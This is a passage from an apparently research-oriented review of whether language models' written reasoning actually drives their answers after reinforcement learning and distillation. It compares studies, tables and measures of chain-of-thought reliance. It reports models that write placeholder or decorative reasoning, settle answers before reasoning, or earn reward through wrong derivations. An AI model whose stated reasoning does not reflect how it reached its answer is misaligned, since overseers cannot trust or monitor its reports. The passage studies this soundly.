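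Training raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Yu and colleagues conclude that where CIR is close to 0, the model had in effect chosen its answer before it started reasoning.

Sometimes there was also very little reasoning to rely on. In the runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the length of the reasoning correlated with CIR at 0.70 and with SR at 0.59. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on number grids called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt's formatting instructions. A low CIR can therefore mean either that the model ignores a full derivation or that the text has no content to use.

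The same reward affected the model's reasoning differently on two tasks. One, advanced_geometry, includes finding a triangle's orthocentre, the point where its three altitudes meet. After training, the model worked out slopes and line equations and calculated where the lines cross, and its CIR rose. In the other, manipulate_matrix, the model applies a series of operations to a small grid of numbers, such as mirroring it, cropping it and setting multiples of seven to zero. Accuracy improved here too, but the reasoning shrank to a list of the operations without the intermediate grids, so a reader couldn't recover the answer from this text alone. Yu and colleagues think the model learned shortcuts instead of carrying out the steps in writing.

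The geometry example is uncertain. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues write that both scores fell on advanced_geometry for the same 3-billion-parameter model, and they quote reasoning that had shrunk to an instruction to use the orthocentre formula. This remark appears among results for other models, so it may be about one of those instead.

Results for the other models were broadly similar. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SR generally rose, but CIR still ended near 0 on some tasks. Switching to Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, made no clear difference on the five tasks where the researchers tried it. With either algorithm, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 91a + 101 = 2103 line by line, but on a small sudoku it wrote only that it would fill in the grid according to the rules.

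### Training a model to answer directly

If the model doesn't use its reasoning on some tasks, it should learn them equally well without reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a second set of models with the same settings but a prompt that started the answer immediately after the question. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate.

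This control is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on how CIR weights early and late tokens. It shows that written reasoning contributed nothing to the accuracy gained on the low-scoring tasks. It doesn't rule out that reasoning could help on these tasks, and on eight of them, models that first imitated a stronger model's reasoning later reached much higher accuracy. Models trained with outcome reward alone had evidently learned to answer without using the text, although a better method existed.

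In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to read five candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and give a final answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.05. The responses quickly became shorter, and the models often wrote the placeholder "reasoning process here" instead of reasoning. Versions trained without a reasoning section were only slightly less accurate.

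The likely cause here is that the prompt usually contained the right answer, and choosing among five finished solutions apparently takes little writing. The largest model answered 93.3% of GSM8K problems correctly, and for 87.7% of all problems it did so by copying the answer from one of those solutions.

On harder problems, outcome reward can instead bring back reasoning that the prompt was meant to suppress. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which can work with or without a separate reasoning section. When the prompt supplies an empty reasoning section, the model goes straight to its response. The researchers trained the models in this mode with GRPO and tested them on AIME problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, while its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Expressions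 such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common.

Training mostly recovered behavior the model already had. When the researchers took the small part of its activations that best separates the two modes and reset it to the original model's values, 75% of the improvement disappeared. When they amplified the weight changes from training, without training further, accuracy reached 72%, just short of the 74% that the original model scores with its reasoning section.

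These results suggest that a model trained "without thinking" as a control may still reason in its visible response. The control that Yu and colleagues used avoids this problem because Qwen2.5 has no separate thinking mode and the prompt left no room for text before the answer.

### When the model's own reasoning is too weak

The outcome depends partly on where the model starts. In the 40 runs by Yu and colleagues, tasks with a higher CIR before training tended to have a higher CIR afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40. For SR, the correlation was 0.62. GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model already produces, so some of the initial differences between tasks should persist.

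*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a weak starting model can be hard to improve. Such a model often makes a mistake after a correct step, so correct steps lead to right answers too rarely for training to reinforce them. Training may then converge on an inferior solution.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on questions about networks of ten yes-or-no variables. A typical question asks how likely one variable is to be true given the value of another, which requires summing over the variables in between. An answer counted as correct only if it was accurate to about 0.01.

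Before training, models of all three sizes tried to write out the sums, but the smallest rarely succeeded. After training, the smallest model gave its answers directly, while the two larger models still wrote out the sums. The smallest model was also less accurate than a counterpart trained on labelled examples to give answers directly.

The models in Qi and colleagues' experiment could drop their reasoning because the task hardly required any. Lu and colleagues' smallest model reached the same result for a different reason. Their questions do require calculation, but the model calculated so badly that writing it out brought little reward. A 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned without any extra training did better on these questions than one trained to answer directly, so written reasoning was useful to a model that could do it well.

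Yu and colleagues found that CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all forty tasks, larger accuracy gains went with larger SR gains (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the link with CIR was weak and could be due to chance (0.17, p = 0.31).

The 50-point mark is specific to these runs. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose only 45 points, from 11% to 56%, but CIR still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

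Their sample response from that run shows that a model can rely more on its reasoning without reasoning better. The problem is to find the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. Before training, the model described the two boundaries and stopped. Afterwards, it wrote a long calculation that mistook the region for a triangle, put the corners in the wrong places, and multiplied half the base of 6 by the height of 1.5. This also gives 4.5, so the response would receive the full reward.

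### The tests behind the more favourable verdict

Fu and colleagues used two interventions. One replaced the model's written reasoning with randomized reasoning and left the question unchanged. The other kept the reasoning and added a biased instruction such as "I think the answer is w", where w is a wrong answer.

They report each effect as a share of the largest possible drop in accuracy. On three-digit multiplication, for example, random reasoning lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 99% to 65.2%, a drop of 33.8 points, or 34.1% of the possible 99. If an intervention raised accuracy, they recorded no effect. They then used a significance test to decide whether each effect counted, which gives four possible combinations.

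| Structure | Random reasoning lowers accuracy | Biased instruction lowers accuracy | Interpretation by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | yes | no | the model derives its answer from the reasoning |
| Common cause | no | yes | the reasoning explains an answer the model already holds |
| Full connection | yes | yes | a mixture of both |
| Isolation | no | no | the model has memorized the answer |

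Fu and colleagues regard the causal chain as ideal. Their labels for the other structures are open to question. For example, they classify GPT-4's result on GSM8K as isolation because it scored 94.6% with its own reasoning and 93.2% with random reasoning, and biased instructions made no difference. But a model that ignored the random text and solved the problem again from the question would produce the same results without having memorized anything.

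For reasoning models, Fu and colleagues separately replaced the long thinking and the shorter solution that follows it, and counted reasoning as effective if either replacement lowered accuracy. They tested each model on six sets of mathematics and logic problems. The last column of the table adds up the causal chains and full connections, the cases where random reasoning had a significant effect.

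| Model | Main training | Causal chain | Reasoning had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | mixed | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distillation | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 |
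| GPT-4 | human feedback | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 6 |

Fu and colleagues conclude from the share of causal chains that RLVR gives models a better causal structure and that distillation doesn't. But the last column doesn't support the claim that distilled models rely less on their reasoning. Random reasoning affected them on at least as many tasks as it affected QwQ-32B. They had fewer causal chains because biased instructions also affected them, in some cases only slightly. On multiplication, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wasn't labelled a causal chain because biased instructions had an effect of 2.3%.

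The random-replacement test also has the weakness that Garcia found in other tests on finished texts. If the random text contains a wrong result, the model may copy it. Replacing R1's long thinking while leaving its finished solution in place changed accuracy by at most 1.9%, as we would expect if the model reads its answer from the solution. This result doesn't show whether R1 needed the thinking to write that solution.

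Fu and colleagues also tested one model family, Mistral-7B, at each of the usual stages of assistant training. Random reasoning had an average effect of 39.9% on the pretrained model, 32.4% after instruction tuning and 30.1% after further training on human preferences. The pretrained model needed four worked examples in its prompt to show it how to respond, and the researchers gave the two later versions the same examples. Adding worked examples to GPT-3.5's prompt increased the effect of its reasoning from 40.3% to between 47% and 50%, so the Mistral figures may be higher than they would be without examples.

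### Two GRPO runs from related starting points

Fu and colleagues provide better evidence about outcome reward in the experiments where they trained the models themselves. They ran GRPO on mathematics word problems for 2,000 steps, starting once from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and once from the base model, which was pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The table gives the size of each effect before and after training.

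| Effect on accuracy (%) | Instruct, before | Instruct, after | Base, before | Base, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reasoning: MATH-500 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 79.4 | 87.7 |
| Random reasoning: addition | 69.3 | 93.8 | 5.1 | 97.8 |
| Random reasoning: multiplication | 72.3 | 72.4 | 48.0 | 80.4 |
| Random reasoning: ProofWriter | 49.9 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 58.3 |
| Random reasoning: FOLIO | 58.1 | 46.0 | 63.1 | 53.9 |
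| Random reasoning: LogiQA | 27.3 | 27.7 | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| Random reasoning: average | 61.2 | 58.7 | 41.2 | 64.9 |
| Biased instruction: average | 7.5 | 5.5 | 56.0 | 15.4 |
| Number of causal chains | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA are sets of logic problems. In the instruct run, the number of causal chains rose from one to four, which Fu and colleagues call the largest gain in causality of any method they tried, but the average effect of the reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. Excluding addition, the average fell from 59.6% to 51.6%.

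MATH-500, ProofWriter and LogiQA became causal chains after training. The reasoning already had a significant effect on the answer in all three before training, so their labels changed only because biased instructions lost influence. The effect of these instructions fell from 13.1% to 0 on MATH-500 and from 11.2% to 1.5% on ProofWriter. On LogiQA, a drop from 3.1% to 1.9% was enough to change the label. On addition, the effect of a biased instruction rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

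Resisting a user's wrong suggestion is useful, but it is separate from relying on written reasoning. A model whose answer depended on neither the suggestion nor its written reasoning would resist the suggestion equally well.

Reliance did increase in the base run, where the average effect of random reasoning rose from 41.2% to 64.9%, almost entirely because of the arithmetic tasks and ProofWriter. This run still ended with only two causal chains, because biased instructions continued to affect the other four tasks. The number of causal chains therefore rose more in the other run, even though reliance fell slightly there.

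With outcome reward, the base model's average effect of reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks rose from 26.5% to 97.4% by the first checkpoint, at 600 steps, and was 89.1% at the end of training. The instruct model had effects of about 70% on these tasks without any GRPO. Some of the base model's increase could therefore come from learning to treat worked steps as part of an answer, which instruction tuning can also teach.

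### Distillation and reinforcement learning on the same data

Fu and colleagues also compared distillation with RLVR directly. They trained two copies of the Qwen2.5-3B base model on the same dataset of mathematics problems, one by imitation and the other with GRPO. They tested both models on MATH-500 and on a version of it with one or two irrelevant numerical facts added to each problem. For example, one original problem is to find f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0) for a given function f, and the altered version also includes the statement that a = 7 and b = −5.

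The distilled model scored higher on the original problems, but the GRPO model scored higher on the altered ones. Further training a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation with GRPO raised both scores and narrowed the gap between them. Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation makes models depend on superficial features of a problem and that RLVR reduces this dependence.

The comparison is well controlled, since both methods used the same starting model and data, but it measures how easily a model gets distracted. A distracted model's answer can still depend completely on its reasoning, as when the model uses the irrelevant 7 in its written calculation and gives the wrong answer that results. Fu and colleagues did not apply the random-replacement test to these two models, so we don't know from this experiment which one relied more on its written reasoning.

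In the two longer GRPO runs, the gap between original and altered problems shrank as the number of causal chains grew (correlation −0.68, p = 0.065). This link is unsurprising, because the number of causal chains also depends heavily on whether irrelevant text in the prompt misleads the model. The p-value matches a sample of eight checkpoints, two of which would be the starting points, where the changes in the gap and in the number of chains are both zero by definition.

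### Judging the quality of images

A small mistake in reasoning can make a mathematical answer wrong. Visual judgements are less exact than mathematical answers and may depend less on written steps. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning for image classification can work better without written reasoning than with it, especially in smaller models.

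Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied models that rate the quality of an image from 1 to 5, aiming to match the average of many people's ratings. They used GRPO to train versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images as well as text. One kind of reward required the model's score to be close enough to the human average, and another required the model to rank pairs of images correctly. Neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

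To test whether the models relied on their reasoning, the researchers kept the image but replaced the reasoning with what the model had written about a different, randomly chosen image. In another test, they replaced it with filler of the same length. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' scores in these tests and human ratings on KADID-10k, a set of artificially degraded images that the trained models had learned from. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in order, and 0 means none.

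| Model | Own reasoning | Swapped reasoning, ratings of the image shown | Swapped reasoning, ratings of the other image | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 7B, rewarded for close scores | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 7B, rewarded for ranking | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 32B, rewarded for close scores | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

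Before training, both models rated the image described in the text and practically ignored the image they were given. After training, the smaller models mostly based their ratings on the image they were given. The larger one still followed the swapped text more than the image, but less completely than before.

Filler hardly changed any of the results, even before training. These models could judge an image about equally well without a description, but they followed a description when they had one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* makes the same distinction between needing the reasoning and being constrained by it. Training made these models less constrained by their reasoning, which they hardly needed before or after training.

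The trained models' reasoning was nevertheless more useful. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model received the trained model's text about the same image, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. Giving the trained model the untrained model's text lowered its correlation only from 0.89 to 0.88. The trained model was more affected at 32 billion parameters, where the untrained model's text lowered its correlation from 0.82 to 0.66. The trained model's text raised the untrained model's correlation from 0.58 to 0.79. Outcome reward had improved both the text and how the model uses an image and a text to produce a score.

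Li and colleagues also tried to change the scores by shifting the model's internal state at the last token of the reasoning toward higher or lower quality. The rank correlation changed by at most 0.005. This is only weak evidence that the models don't rely on their reasoning, because raising every score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. The untrained models responded as little as the trained ones, although the swap had shown that they followed their reasoning text closely.

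A study of arithmetic also suggests that the change occurs when the model gives its answer. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 checkpoints from the outcome-reward training of OLMo-2-1B, as its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. A probe distinguished early from late checkpoints with an AUC of 0.93 using activations at the answer token, but was close to chance using those at the reasoning steps. Probes for planted mistakes worked about equally well throughout training.

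The paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study would miss any earlier change, and the total gain was only 3.3 points. The probes also show where activations differ, but not whether the answer depends on the text.

### What outcome reward teaches about hints

Outcome reward can also make a model's answer depend more on text other than its reasoning. Li and colleagues added a sentence to the rating prompt saying the image came from a good or a bad source. The sentence agreed with the human rating on about 90% of the training images for one model, while for a control model they assigned it at random.

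When the sentence was accurate in testing, the first model did better than the control, with a correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.82. When the researchers reversed the sentences, the first model's correlation fell to −0.03, while the control's stayed at 0.82. The model also learned to use the length of the prompt, a meaningless signal, when good images came with a neutral sentence repeated eight times and bad images came with the sentence once.

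The control models, which were trained with random suggestions, learned to ignore them. Before training, a suggested rating of 4.5 instead of 1.5 raised the model's own scores by an average of 0.82 points. After training, the difference was less than 0.01. Outcome reward can therefore teach a model to follow a suggestion or to ignore it, depending on whether the suggestion predicted the right answer in the training data. Fu and colleagues credit RLVR with making models resist biased instructions, but that resistance may come as much from the data as from the method.

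### Where the findings still conflict

The disagreement is partly due to the choice of tasks. Fu and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on mathematics and logic, where writing out its reasoning usually helps a small model. Many of the tasks on which Yu and colleagues found low scores involve grids, bits and board positions, and training without reasoning worked equally well on them. On MATH, Yu and colleagues found that CIR more than doubled, which is closer to Fu and colleagues' favourable result.

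Training can increase a model's reliance on its reasoning only if that reliance starts low. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the base model hardly used its reasoning for addition at first, but its reliance rose quickly during training. The instruct model already depended on its reasoning for most tasks, and its average reliance hardly changed. Yu and colleagues started only from instruct models, so their experiments have no counterpart to the base model's large early increase.

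The measures also test different behaviors. CIR rises if the model becomes sure of its answer later in its own text. Random replacement tests whether the model follows text it would not have written. A model could learn to work out more of its answer in writing and also become better at rejecting someone else's bad reasoning, in which case the two measures would move in opposite directions.

This may be what happened in mathematics, but the evidence is inconclusive. Yu and colleagues found that CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 on the hardest MATH problems. On MATH-500, which comes from the same benchmark, Fu and colleagues found that the effect of random reasoning fell from 90.2% to 72.9% in the instruct run. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and found that filler lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.59 both early and late in training. Fu and colleagues calculate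 their effects as a share of the model's accuracy with its reasoning intact. Measured that way, the loss in Qwen3-8B rose from 69% to 76%, but mainly because its accuracy with reasoning intact fell from 0.85 to 0.78 during the run.

The effect of model size is also unclear. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept their written calculations, and the larger image model continued to follow its text more than the smaller ones did. But larger models can answer more questions without writing anything, and Yu and colleagues still found tasks with a CIR near 0 at 7 billion parameters. They chose their tasks to suit the 3-billion-parameter model, and the 7-billion-parameter model started with less room to improve.

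## Learning from another model's reasoning

Outcome reward can only reinforce reasoning that a model already produces, and the smallest model Lu and colleagues trained wrote reasoning that was too poor for it to benefit. Distillation avoids this problem by giving the student model finished reasoning to imitate, but it involves no check on whether the student's answers depend on the reasoning it learns to write.

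### What imitation optimizes

During distillation, the student reads a question and part of the teacher's text, then predicts the teacher's next token. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

loss = −[log p(t_1 | q) + log p(t_2 | q, t_1) + … + log p(t_n | q, t_1, …, t_(n−1))]

Here q is the question, t_1 to t_n are the tokens of the teacher's reasoning and answer, and p is the probability the student gives to each token. With natural logarithms, a token that the student gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

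Suppose models A and B both learn from a text that solves the Huhulian problem and ends with 7.2%. Model A predicts the final figure from the written calculation, while model B works it out from the question. If they give it the same probability, they have the same loss, so training does not favor one over the other.

Imitation may still indirectly teach the student to rely on its reasoning. A teacher's reasoning usually states the result before the final answer. When a question is too hard for the student to answer directly, it can predict the final answer only by using that text. The student also gets no practice at answering without reasoning. This would fit Garcia's finding that a model distilled from R1 nearly always followed a wrong last line in its reasoning.

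The R1 distillations are the standard example. They were trained on about 800,000 samples without any reinforcement learning. Four are based on Qwen2.5 and two on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

A model can learn to reason from much less data. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's responses, which raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 56.7%. Updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters worked about as well as updating them all. Training on short textbook-style solutions instead lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 70.4%.

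*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng et al., 2026) argues that imitation can't teach a student which parts of the reasoning matter, because the loss weights every token equally, whether it belongs to a filler phrase or to the step that solves the problem. The weights are equal, but a phrase that the student already predicts well adds almost nothing to the loss. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also gives every token in a response the same score. The more important difference is that reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts by whether they succeed, whereas imitation never tests whether the student's text leads to the right answer.

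### A few expert solutions before outcome reward

Yu and colleagues tested what happens when a model imitates good reasoning before training with outcome reward. They chose eight of their forty tasks in which CIR and SR had ended close to 0, including small sudokus, counting bits and matrix manipulation. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote solutions with clear intermediate steps, as if teaching a student. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions and then ran GRPO as before. They left the final answers out of the imitation stage because they wanted to teach a strategy and not the task itself.

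| Expert solutions | CIR after GRPO | SR after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

During GRPO, CIR fell from about 0.1 and SR from about 0.2 without expert solutions, but both rose with them. The same reward therefore increased or decreased the model's reliance on its reasoning, depending on what the model could already write. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert solutions, but kept improving with the larger sets of solutions and ended between 50% and 63%.

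Yu and colleagues suggest that the untrained model could rarely write the reasoning these tasks require. As a made-up example, suppose one response in a thousand works through a grid step by step. With 20,000 questions and eight responses to each, only about 160 responses would do so, and more than 99% of the groups of eight would contain none for GRPO to reinforce. Now suppose that imitation raises the share to half, and that these responses are right 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. An average group would then contain 2.4 right answers with worked steps and 0.8 without, so GRPO could reinforce the worked steps.

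The accuracy gain suggests that the new reasoning probably affects the models' answers. In the earlier control on tasks with low scores, models trained to answer directly did at least as well as models trained to reason, but here the models with better reasoning were right far more often. The 64 examples are unlikely to have taught the models the tasks themselves, since training on 20,000 questions with GRPO had not.

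The experiment doesn't show which feature of the solutions helped. Yu and colleagues note that the solutions supplied both a strategy and cues about format. The study doesn't include a comparison with equally long solutions to unrelated problems, which would have separated the two.

### Wrong, irrelevant and shuffled reasoning

Li and colleagues deliberately damaged the teacher's text. They took 4,618 correct responses by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, altered them in different ways, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

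| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct responses | 66.3 |
| Responses with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, only the final solution kept | 49.5 |
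| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters far more than the content of individual steps. The collapse to 2.7% contradicts the strong version of this claim. A short calculation may explain why the collapse was so sudden. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the original digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each of the others with probability 0.07. A student that can tell from the context which digit belongs there will still learn that it is the most likely one, so training on many such texts can teach correct arithmetic even though most of the digits are wrong. When all digits are replaced, each has a probability of 0.1, and the student can no longer learn which one is correct.

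The responses with wrong answers are also only mildly damaged, since a long attempt at a hard problem can contain many sound steps before it fails.

Shuffling the reasoning steps did more harm, and models trained on the shuffled steps learned to write disordered reasoning. More than 92% of their responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The responses also referred to earlier calculations that didn't exist.

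Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further by pairing each problem with reasoning about a different one. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each model learned from logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, that listed each cell the search considered and its estimated cost. Because the format is exact, a program could check every step. In the swapped condition, each maze came with its correct path but another maze's log.

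On mazes without loops, models trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, those trained on correct logs solved 79.9%, and those trained on swapped logs solved 83.3%. On mazes with randomly placed walls, models trained on correct logs solved 56.2% and those trained on swapped logs solved 89.1%. The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given.

These results don't show that the models trained on correct logs ignored what they wrote. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs. Accuracy first fell as the share of swapped logs increased, then recovered as it approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning. The dip could also occur because models learn to use logs that are always relevant and ignore logs that never are, but have trouble with a mixture. Relying on a log can also lower accuracy, because an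 error in the log can spoil the path. This could be one reason correct logs led to worse results on the mazes with random walls.

GRPO training then rewarded only the path. It raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% for the models trained on correct logs of mazes with random walls, while the share of correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, nearly all the logs accompanying correct paths remained valid.

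Irrelevant reasoning doesn't work as training data for every task. In the experiment by Puduppully and colleagues, models trained on solutions to other word problems did far worse than those trained on the right solutions. One possible reason is that a model writes a long path through a maze one move at a time, so it can do some step-by-step work within the answer, which it can't do when the answer to a word problem is a single number.

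### Tasks that hardly need the reasoning

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test on reading questions. One question is where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University. The correct reasoning gives the question type and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect reasoning gives the wrong type and quotes an irrelevant fact, but the training example still ends with the right answer.

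The researchers used three sets of questions. CoTemp QA covers events that overlap in time, MARCO is made from real web searches, and bAbI is made from simple invented stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training.

| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
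| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct reasoning beat incorrect reasoning in four of the seven comparisons. The answers-only column is within four points of the best result in every row except one. These students could learn to find the answer in a passage without writing anything first, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where they need to reason.

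The incorrect reasoning may also have been less damaging than intended. On MARCO, the Llama student trained on irrelevant facts picked out the correct fact in 43.9% of its own responses, compared with 21.4% for the student trained on correct facts.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained student models on R1's reasoning about the CoTemp questions. This reasoning led to the highest accuracy in most of the models they tried, but people who were shown four kinds of reasoning rated it the hardest to follow. The short, correct reasoning was easy to follow but led to the lowest accuracy.

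### Training data and the student's own text

These experiments support the claim that reasoning can be useful training data even when it is partly wrong, and sometimes when it is irrelevant. They do not show that a student's own reasoning has little effect on its answers. To test that, researchers would have to change the reasoning the trained student writes, which none of these three studies did.

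Either claim can be true without the other. A student trained on solutions with corrupted digits may still learn to calculate correctly in writing and depend on every line for its answer, while one trained on flawless solutions may learn to answer directly from the question and write out a solution it doesn't use.

The swapped mazes come closest to supporting both claims. A log of another maze can't show the model which path to take, so its content is probably decorative. The model still did far better than one trained on paths alone, perhaps because the extra tokens gave it more computation or because it learned something about mazes from the logs during training. On one reading question, the Llama student also gave a correct answer that can't have come from the fact it quoted. After training on incorrect reasoning, it quoted a sentence about a job at a Royal Air Force college, then answered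 "History Museum of Armenia".

Valmeekam and colleagues got the maze result by changing the training data. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes them as replacing "a model's correct 'traces'" with irrelevant ones, which sounds like a change to the finished model's reasoning. In the same essay, Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on both the maze and the reading studies, compares the written reasoning to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter but related ones may help. Even on this view, the text can influence the answer.

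Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's models reason as a human would, and he dismissed earlier critical results from Apple as a quirk of obsolete models. The researchers interviewed agreed that findings from small open models may not hold for the newest systems. This caveat applies especially to the maze models, which were trained only on mazes.

### Training on second thoughts

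Distilled students also copy the teacher's habit of checking an answer after reaching it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined whether copying this habit teaches students to correct themselves. They used a language model to find every point at which a response states a possible answer, and called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection.

More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged in eight reasoning models, which included three R1 distillations and R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Usually, fewer than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Distilled models and models trained with reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern.

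Kang and colleagues then varied how much reflection the training data contained. They took responses by R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the correct answer more than six times, cut them off at the first statement, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the teacher model finish from there. They kept each dataset at 28 million tokens, so the number of questions fell from 6,754 in the dataset with the shortest reasoning to 3,405 in the one with the longest.

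With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, two students, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 4.05 points higher on average after training on the longest version than on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3, even though the students wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. Kang and colleagues suggest that the student learns several ways to solve a problem from the reflections, which helps it solve the next problem on the first attempt.

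These datasets contained mostly confirmations, so students had few examples of correction to imitate. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore chose 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both a response with a successful correction and one that only confirmed right answers. They varied the share of problems paired with the correcting response from 0% to 100%.

Training on responses that included corrections made no clear difference to how often the students corrected a wrong answer. For the Llama student, the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one was 5.0% after training with no corrections and 5.3% after training with corrections throughout. For the Qwen student, it was 4.1% and 3.6%. This may be because the loss also trains the student to imitate the wrong answer that comes before a correction, so the student learns to write the mistake as well as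 to fix it.

Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. When developers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B further with outcome reward, the accuracy of its first answers rose by 4.6 points, and the contribution of later corrections rose by 0.3. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.7 and 0.1. In both imitation and reinforcement learning, most of the useful reasoning comes before the first answer, and a student can depend heavily on that reasoning while still writing thousands of tokens that don't change its answer.

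### Copying the length of the reasoning

Hu and colleagues tested whether students write more when a problem is harder, as their teacher does. The tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes, and the researchers measured each problem's difficulty by how long people took to solve it. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of this time with the logarithm of the number of tokens the model wrote.

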